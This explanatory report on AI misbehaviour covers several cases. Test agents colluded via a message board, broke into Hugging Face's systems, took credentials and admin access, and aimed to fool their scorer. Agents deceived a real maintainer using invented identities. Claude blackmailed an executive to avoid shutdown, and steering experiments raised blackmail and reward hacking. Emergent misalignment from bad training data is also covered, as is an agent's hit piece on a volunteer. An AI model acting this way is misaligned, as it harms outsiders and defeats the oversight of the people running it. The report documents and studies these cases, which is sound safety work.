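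In one test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they think the situation is made up, though this holds only if the model's written conclusion accurately reflects how it was treating the situation.

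### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did real damage to a company. OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to use a particular security flaw to obtain a piece of hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

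Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared software service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

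Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used other people's accounts on outside services, four in all according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

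The fullest account of what the agents were trying to do is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

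They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for records that would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

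OpenAI gives a somewhat different explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR had AI reviewers sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared equipment more generally. The reviewers judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR's emphasis on the scorer seems right, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

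None of the motives on METR's list is hostility towards Hugging Face, though reviewers can miss a motive that they aren't looking for. The agents' behaviour fits a lack of hostility too. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's investigation, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulated the result. An attacker might do this to avoid detection, but would have little reason to if the aim were to cause damage. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating looked for a route through Hugging Face's systems to the software it had been told to attack. When a search found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing that route, although its record ended soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

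The distribution of tasks discussed on the board is harder to explain by ill will, because hatred of Hugging Face would not have depended on an agent's task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The comparison is confounded, because agents on impossible tasks also spent longer exploring and so had more chance of finding the board. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

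### What the agents knew and whom they helped

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that doing so was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One gave its reasons for going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Therac-25, by contrast, had no information about what it was doing to the patient, and the hospital software had none about fairness.

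Some agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset for access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely had much effect on what agents did. Its search found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents did.

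In terms of the dam builder's formula, these agents behaved as though outsiders' interests had some weight, but usually too little to change the decision. This is an analogy, because nobody has measured such a weight inside the models. Still, it suggests that complete indifference describes them poorly.

The agents treated each other much better. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked ending their own runs so that others might learn about the scorer. METR's reviewers found that the reasons of 21 of the 100 agents included a wish to help peers or the group. In *AI for the Common Good?* (2026), the historian Jocelyn Olcott describes AI agents as famously "unburdened by emotional attachments and group loyalties" and wonders whether people can learn from their cooperation.

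The agents' cooperation made the attack on Hugging Face worse. Together they did things that a single agent probably could not have done, and their readiness to help each other brought hundreds of them into the attack. A system can be considerate towards its own group and careless of everyone else, as people often are. It can also cooperate without being fond of its group. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so its cooperation may have been a learned habit that carried over to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it.

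### Deceiving people on the live internet

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found worse conduct towards individual people. It had given agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge and internet access, with the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

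Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. We should be careful with these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left.

In the most serious episode, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The attempt would have harmed people if it had succeeded, but the maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm in the outside world.

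Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to persistent pursuit of the task, which is roughly how the argument from indifference would explain it. The agent needed the maintainer's approval and deceived him to get it. We would expect a hostile agent to deceive him too, but hostility would help explain the agent's behavior only if it had done something to him that the task gave it no reason to do, and AISI reports nothing like that.

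AISI is less certain about whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person. It found mixed evidence on when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it believed that it was in a fictional exercise. If the agent mistook the internet for part of the exercise, its actions might be only weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

The record makes it hard to believe that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products, a suspicion the law firm Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. A government institute with no model to sell reported the agents that were on the internet, along with its own mistakes.

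### How far the evidence reaches

Most of what we know about these agents' motives comes from the reasoning they wrote before acting. This evidence is useful, since the agents wrote quite openly about cheating, but it may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Written reasoning can therefore omit something that affected the answer, so we can't rule out a motive like resentment just because a model never mentioned it.

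METR's investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable, so the review might also have missed malice.

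A more reliable test is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes, as Lynch and colleagues did when they removed the threat of shutdown. Other researchers have since altered a model's internal states in the blackmail scenario. METR could not run the model that led the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI says its own researchers could not run it either. The questions METR agreed to answer also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models and study the training data after serious incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

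OpenAI's own review found that training had rewarded the wrong behavior. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. During one of the main model's training runs, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often. This supports the idea that a system comes to pursue success by whatever means training has rewarded. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face often had no clear plan for how it would help them and were only looking for something interesting, so some of their behavior may have been incoherent error rather than the steady pursuit of an objective.

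The agents' instructions also mattered. ExploitGym told agents to use only the intended flaw, so the agents at Hugging Face broke an explicit rule. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet, and a mistake in some of its prompts led agents to believe they could not finish without going beyond the task. The mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI has since found in preliminary tests that its models' tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they have the instructions and software it gives customers. A fixed hatred or a fixed determination to win at any cost would probably not weaken so easily when the instructions changed.

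People also missed several chances to intervene. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, and says OpenAI considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the person on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI was in much the same position as the owner of the rotten tree after the surveyor's warning.

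### The distance from catastrophe

None of these agents is known to have physically injured anyone. The Therac-25 was far less intelligent than any of them, but it killed at least three people because it controlled a radiation beam. The hospital software could only rank patients, but it affected a great many of them. How much harm a system does today depends more on what its makers connect it to than on how well it reasons.

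The agents provide evidence for parts of the argument from indifference. They pursued an outcome that did not include the welfare of the people in their way, and they gathered credentials and computing resources because these might be useful. The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Models in Anthropic's fictional company used blackmail to try to avoid being shut down, whereas some agents on the message board agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs. Both results are consistent with instrumental convergence, because staying switched on is only a means to a goal. Many of the message board agents believed they had already failed their tasks, so they had little reason to protect their runs.

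A catastrophe would require much more than this. The agents' goal was to pass a test, which can be completed, and they showed no sign of aiming to control people or to keep anything once the test was over. They also failed at much of what they tried. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded accomplished nothing, and METR did not see the agents find a general way to fool the scorer.

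The premise that nothing would be strong enough to stop the system was false in these cases, but only narrowly. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were involved until 20 July. AISI says that in several of its cases an alert person, rather than any technical barrier, made the difference between failure and success.

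On 19 July, agents still running inside OpenAI gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in the first hours of the next day, and shut down the tests. To cause the disaster in Bostrom's argument, a system would have to keep such access while people tried to take it away.

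## Emotion-like states and learned hostility in language models

METR could not examine the internals of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but researchers at Anthropic found patterns inside their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to desperation, calm, anger and many other emotions. Strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed how likely the model was to blackmail someone. The common assumption that machines have no emotions therefore needs qualifying for language models, at least if an emotion means a state that shapes behaviour, whether or not it is felt.

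Such patterns could plausibly arise from how language models are trained. Unlike Deep Blue, a language model learns to predict human writing, and it will do better if it keeps track of what the people in that writing feel, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play the role of an assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

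### How the researchers found the patterns

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in many successive layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the combination of these numbers that went with each emotion. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate", and for each word had Claude write short stories about a character who felt that emotion. Claude wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, more than 200,000 in all.

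The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, starting about 50 words in, when the emotion should have become apparent. They then calculated

pattern for desperation = average activity in desperation stories − average activity in all the stories

and did the same for the other emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. If one of the numbers averages 0.9 in the desperation stories and 0.4 across all of them, its entry in the desperation pattern is 0.5. The researchers also removed the main ways in which activity varies in emotionally neutral text, since those presumably have nothing to do with emotion.

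A pattern found this way might respond only to certain words, so the researchers tested the patterns on a large collection of other documents. Each pattern was most active in passages that expressed the matching emotion. The researchers also wrote messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from somebody with no job, no savings and an eviction notice.

In one test, a user tells the model that he has taken some Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for advice. Only the dose changed between prompts. As it rose towards a lethal level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker just before the model replied. In another version, the user says he feels great and wants more. A dangerous dose still strengthened the "terrified" pattern, so the pattern was tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

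A pattern could have all these properties without influencing what the model does. To test this, the researchers used steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model works. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and scored the activities on the scale used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Then they added a pattern while the model was reading half of the activities. The "blissful" pattern raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. With changes of that size, an activity that the model had been choosing half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time under the "blissful" pattern and about 15 per cent under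 the "hostile" one.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The researchers next used a version of Anthropic's earlier blackmail experiment, in which a model about to be replaced discovers an executive's affair. In a summary published with the paper, Anthropic said that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 per cent of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

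The "desperate" pattern first became active while the model was reading emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so at that point the pattern reflected the executive's desperation. It became active again when the model began writing its own response, and rose sharply as the model reasoned that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail. When the model went back to ordinary emails, the pattern returned to its usual level.

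Steering showed that the pattern helped cause the blackmail. The model blackmailed more often when the researchers added desperation and less often when they added calm. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critique of the study, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report a blackmail rate of 72 per cent with more desperation and less calm, and 0 per cent with the opposite. In one trial with the "calm" pattern reduced, the model wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

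According to the argument from indifference, a system harms people because of its objective and its opportunities. Here the researchers changed neither, but the rate of blackmail rose from zero to nearly three in four. To predict what this model would do to the executive, we would need to know something about its internal state as well as its objective.

A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. It harmed the executive in a way that undermined its own objective, which is the closest these experiments come to the malicious dam builder's negative *c*. This is still weak evidence of a wish to hurt him, because strong steering can also damage a model's ability to plan, and a model that failed to account for the secret's use as leverage might reveal it without any ill will.

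Reducing the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail. Anthropic suggests that this removed the model's hesitation.

*Gemotions*, an informal replication on a smaller open model, found effects in the same direction but much weaker. The model blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with added desperation and 82 per cent with added calm. Differences that small could easily be chance unless the replication ran several hundred trials of each kind. The rate without steering was also so high that desperation had little room to raise it. So we don't yet know whether the large effects in Claude are typical of language models.

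Anthropic's second test involved reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what the score was meant to measure. The researchers set programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that could add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general.

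The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and faded once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, adding desperation made the model cheat more often, and adding calm made it cheat less often. Sometimes the added desperation increased cheating even though the model's reasoning was calmly worded and showed no sign of desperation.

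Something like desperation may also have contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, where many of the agents faced impossible tasks. But persistence rewarded in training would explain their behaviour without any emotion-like state.

### What kind of state this is

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and say they don't imply any feeling. They also warn that the same method would probably find patterns for hunger or soreness, even though a language model has no body. Finding a pattern for an emotion shows only that the model represents the concept, while the steering experiments show that the concept also affects what the assistant does.

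Unlike a human mood, these states follow the passage the model is processing. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the patterns reflect her grief and may return to the assistant's own situation when the story ends. The researchers found no sign of lasting internal activity that carries the assistant's emotional state from one passage to the next. The model can draw on earlier parts of the conversation, including the emotional activity it produced there, so it can keep track of a state without constantly being in it.

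Hatred has to last longer than resentment, which can pass in a few minutes, and because of this limit the patterns by themselves wouldn't sustain it. A grudge could still persist in text. An agent that keeps notes for itself might record that someone had treated it unfairly and read the note again a week later.

Goldenberg and Gross object to calling these states functional emotions because the patterns do too little of what emotions do. Their objection doesn't depend on the model's lack of a heartbeat or facial expressions, or on its possible lack of feelings. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for an episode and then fade. They see nothing like this in Claude, whose calculation has the same structure whatever it is reading. They think the "desperate" pattern affects the output as any other feature of the context would.

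They also point out that brain scans have not found a consistent signature for each human emotion. The same person's fear may look quite different from one day to another. A single pattern for fear therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what the word means than like being afraid.

I find the second objection stronger than the first. A language model with a fixed structure can still change what it attends to, because the weight it gives each earlier word depends on its internal activity at the time. Researchers could measure whether desperation alters those weights, but the published results mainly concern what the model writes and chooses. Goldenberg and Gross may be right that Claude has only learned to represent emotions. But if a representation of desperation led Claude to blackmail someone, it would matter little to that person whether the desperation was real.

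### Hostility learned from bad code

Steering affects a model only while researchers apply it, but further training changes the model's parameters permanently and can produce hostility that nobody asked for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave human beings or giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions it did this about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

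Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers were the same, but the model did not turn hostile. So the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the hostility, which seems to have depended on the kind of assistant the examples implied, one that quietly gives dangerous code to people who trust it.

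Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined how this happens in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the training data doesn't have to involve programming. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and all of them became misaligned, meaning here that they expressed an intention to harm or control people or recommended illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers gave no such replies. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

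The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a different model, o3-mini, using only a score that was higher when its answers were wrong. The model had no wrong answers to copy. A single number carries very little information about how to be malicious, so Wang and colleagues infer that the training may have drawn on something the model already contained.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million separate features. They compared the features before and after the bad training, picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text during speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in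 the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models largely removed the malice. Several of the other features were connected with sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues explain that a model learns many kinds of character, including bad ones, while learning to predict human writing. In their account, a bad character is more likely than a good one to give wrong answers, so training on wrong answers strengthens the bad character and brings out its other habits, including some that the training did not cover. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of a few of the o3-mini models.

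If this is right, the model's hostility is more like playing a role than holding a grudge. The hostility is a poor match for resentment as Butler and Strawson describe it, because nobody had wronged the model and it had no particular enemy. It also lacks the long history that usually lies behind hatred. An agent playing a villain can still do real harm if it has access to a hospital's computers.

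But these experiments consist largely of answers to questions, and a chatbot gives up nothing by saying that humans should be slaves, so the answers are poor evidence of a negative *c*. Wang and colleagues also report that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not generally malicious. Training on cheating is the more realistic case, because developers accidentally reward cheating far more often than they collect thousands of pieces of bad advice.

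The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. Developers also have to notice the problem before they can fix it. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the model still passed the test for misalignment, even though its "toxic persona" feature had become more active.

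### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent operating outside any laboratory behaved much as if it had taken offence. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on the internet for its owner. It had submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the request. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

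According to Unreplug's *Judge the Code*, the post claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened and was protecting his fiefdom. It called his decision discrimination, used personal information the agent had looked up, and presented invented details as fact. The next day, a second post conceded that the agent had "crossed a line", though nobody could tell whether the agent or a person had written it.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he and his colleagues had set the task aside for people new to programming to learn how to contribute. He had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to do it, and that effort is wasted on an AI agent. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually from people who had read its post but not his.

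The text of the attack contains everything that resentment requires in Strawson's account. In it, the agent claims that it was owed a fair judgment of its code and that Shambaugh denied it one. But an agent trying only to get its code accepted could have written the same post to pressure him. The internet is full of indignant posts by people whose work was rejected, so a language model can produce another without being in any state like theirs, and nobody examined the agent's internal activity.

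It was also unclear at first how much a person was involved. Shambaugh considered two explanations. Either someone had told the agent to write the attack or to retaliate against people who crossed it, or the behaviour had come from its "soul" document, a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can rewrite. The standard file tells the agent to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated, and an indignant blog post fits the last two of those instructions. Shambaugh suggests that such an agent might have treated his refusal as an attack on its identity.

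Shambaugh later obtained a record of the agent's activity. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. He regards this as good evidence that it was acting by itself. The record shows that no human was doing all the typing, but a person could still have sent one angry instruction and left the agent running.

The owner then came forward anonymously and, Shambaugh reports, described the agent as a social experiment. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the owner said the agent was supposed to contribute to scientific software and switched between models from several companies. The owner also said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards. The owner released the agent's personality file, which included instructions not to stand down when it was right and to push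 back against anyone who tried to bully it.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that Shambaugh sees a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as the AI, and that the owner has deleted the machine the agent ran on, so outsiders can't check most of this story. If the owner is telling the truth, nobody ordered the attack, but somebody wrote the instructions that made it likely. An agent told not to let people bully it can retaliate simply because it classifies a polite refusal as bullying. The result for Shambaugh was much the same as if the agent had resented him.

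### How training could produce spite

MJ Rathbun's combativeness may have come from a text file that its owner could have edited in a minute. If training made a system want other people to be harmed, that preference would be harder to remove. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers how training might do this. It defines an agent as spiteful if, at least in some circumstances, the agent wants to frustrate others as an end in itself. The definition includes vengefulness, which is wanting to hurt those who seem to have done wrong even when punishing them has no further use.

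Competition can produce spite. Suppose developers put two agents in a game and keep only the one with the higher score. Each agent can add 2 points to its own score or take 5 points from its rival's. Attacking is the better choice because it improves the agent's position relative to its rival by 5 points instead of 2. If the developers kept every agent that reached a certain score, adding the 2 points would be better. After many games in which only the winner is kept, an agent that likes to see rivals lose may do as well as one that works out its advantage each time, and training could favour either.

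Spite can also help an agent by making its threats believable. Others give way if they expect it to fight even when it would lose more than it gained. In the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, the driver with a reputation for recklessness seldom has to swerve.

People often take revenge when it brings them no benefit. A system might also learn this spite if developers train it to imitate human behaviour or to produce what human judges prefer.

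The last possibility is that a system learns something useful and then applies it too widely. For example, agents might each threaten to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works, no agent betrays another during training, so none of them carries out the punishment or learns that it is excessive. The first real betrayal might then set off a response far out of proportion to the offence.

Macé and colleagues give two reasons to worry about spite. First, it can turn disputes into fights. Suppose two machines want the same 100 units of a resource. They can split it evenly or fight, which destroys 40 units and leaves the stronger machine with 42 on average and the weaker with 18. If the stronger machine is indifferent to the other, it settles, because 50 is more than 42. If its *c* is −0.5, it counts every unit the other machine gets as a loss of half a unit. It then chooses to fight, because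 the fight is worth 42 − 9 = 33 to it and the even split is worth 50 − 25 = 25.

The weaker machine could still avoid a fight by offering 56 units. The offer would be worth 56 − 22 = 34 to the spiteful machine, slightly more than fighting, and the weaker machine would keep 44 units instead of 18. But it would need information about the other machine's spite to make that offer. Macé and colleagues trace damaging conflict to this kind of uncertainty about what the other side will accept. People would have the most to lose if one of the machines was acting on their behalf.

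The second reason is that a spiteful machine might cause suffering deliberately, which could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. An indifferent machine might kill people to clear a site, but it would keep them alive in misery only if their suffering happened to be useful.

All of this is theoretical, and Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose training had gone wrong. Some of their suggestions would take little effort, such as choosing agents by their own scores instead of by whether they beat others. They acknowledge that a machine known to be free of spite might get worse deals from ruthless opponents, but they expect this effect to be small. They also note that humans rarely wish to hurt everybody regardless of the circumstances, while the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. If machines pick up spite from us, it seems more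 likely to be the vengeful kind.

According to a comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, spiteful people also tend to have other dark traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and the same may be true of AI systems. Emergent misalignment looks somewhat similar, since a model that learned one bad habit acquired several others.

### Reasoning about machines as if they were people

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI may well destroy us, but they consider it a basic mistake to predict that it will do so out of revenge. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they give the example of AI systems that turn on humanity because they are offended at having worked hard without pay. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the tangle of brain circuits that makes humans vengeful, so nobody should assume without further argument that it would have humanlike emotions.

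Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable system would know exactly what its operators meant but wouldn't care. They are therefore equally critical of the "mere machine" view, in which a system might wipe out humanity because it blindly followed its instructions without realising that people wanted something else. They expect a new kind of entity, unlike either a resentful human or a simple machine, and think it much more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them.

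Anthropic agrees that people should not take a model's emotional language at face value, but argues that some anthropomorphic reasoning is "essential" for understanding how these models behave. Users interact with a character that a model has built from human examples, so terms from human psychology can identify real causes of its behavior. When the researchers call the model desperate, they mean a pattern they can measure and alter.

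Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a further argument, which Anthropic's study provides for at least one model. They also tell readers to look at how an AI system is made and how it behaves. Developers train language models on human writing, and this one behaved differently when researchers changed its level of desperation. I therefore think Anthropic has the stronger position on today's language models. Someone who refused on principle to think of Claude as having anything like desperation would have had no reason to run the experiment.

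The evidence gives much less support to a prediction of revenge. Anthropic found that the "angry" pattern became active when a user wanted help keeping young, poorer people engaged because they spent heavily. In Butler's terms, this is anger at a wrong and not merely at an obstacle. But the wrong was done to others, and the model responded by recognising the request as harmful. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude minds working without pay.

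Yudkowsky and Soares are also talking about systems far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is hard to know how much of what models learn from human text would survive in them. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns come largely from the first stage of training, which uses this text, but that later training changes how active they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less so. Much heavier training by reward might weaken such patterns further, or strengthen those that helped with the task.

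To show that a model could be vengeful in the sense that Claude was desperate, researchers would have to find a pattern for resentment and check that it grows stronger when people treat the model unfairly. They would also have to show that strengthening the pattern makes the model retaliate even when doing so hurts its objective. In the closest result so far, a model exposed the affair and so gave up its leverage, but the researchers had added the anger themselves.

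## Whether a machine without fear, resentment or remorse is safer

A machine that could not resent anyone would never take revenge, but the emotions that make people dangerous also restrain them. Resentment drives feuds, yet it also makes people punish cheats when they gain nothing by it. Fear causes caution as well as panic. Remorse leads people to repair the harm they have done, and compassion sometimes stops them in the middle of an attack. Whether a machine without these emotions is safer therefore depends on what each emotion prevents as well as what it causes, and on whether something else in the machine could prevent the same harms.

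The most thorough debate about whether emotionless machines are safer concerns autonomous weapons. Once a person switches on such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons don't use AI, so we can be much more confident that they have no emotions than we can about a language model like Claude.

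### Soldiers' anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. By "autonomous" he means only that a robot, once given its task, can pick out and attack a target without further human help, not that it has free will. He thinks that soldiers commit many of their crimes out of anger, fear or a wish for vengeance, and that engineers can leave these out of a robot. A robot also has no need to protect itself. A soldier who sees someone reaching into a coat may have to shoot first, whereas a robot can wait to find out whether the person is holding a gun or a telephone.

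Arkin adds that robots will probably have better sensors than people, and that a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes. He claims only that robots might do better than human beings, who set a low standard, not that they would be perfect.

His main evidence about soldiers is a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that the US Army's medical service carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to admit it as those with low levels. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents.

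The survey supports Arkin, but less strongly than his argument requires. The soldiers reported their own conduct, and the question covered broken doors as well as beatings, so 10 per cent is not a rate of war crimes. Angry soldiers may also have seen more fighting, which would have given them more opportunities to mistreat people. Contempt for civilians also differs from rage at them. Some of the soldiers who didn't believe in treating Iraqis with respect may simply have given their welfare very little weight, and a machine could do that too.

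*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes Arkin's side, pointing out that a robot feels no hunger, fatigue or "anger over the death of a friend". People have killed out of that kind of anger. In March 1968, an American infantry company that had recently lost men to mines and booby traps murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. But the soldiers had also understood from their officers that they should treat everyone in the village as an enemy. Robots would not have been angry about the deaths, but with the same instructions they might have killed the same villagers.

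Resentment can also be useful. Butler thought God gave it to people as a weapon against injustice, and an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter shows how this can work. Four players each decided how much of their money to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to each player, so a contribution of one unit earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. When players could not punish each other, contributions fell from round to round. When they could pay one unit to take three from another player, many punished those who gave little, and contributions rose. The groups changed every round, so a punisher never got the money back. Players said that free riders made them angry.

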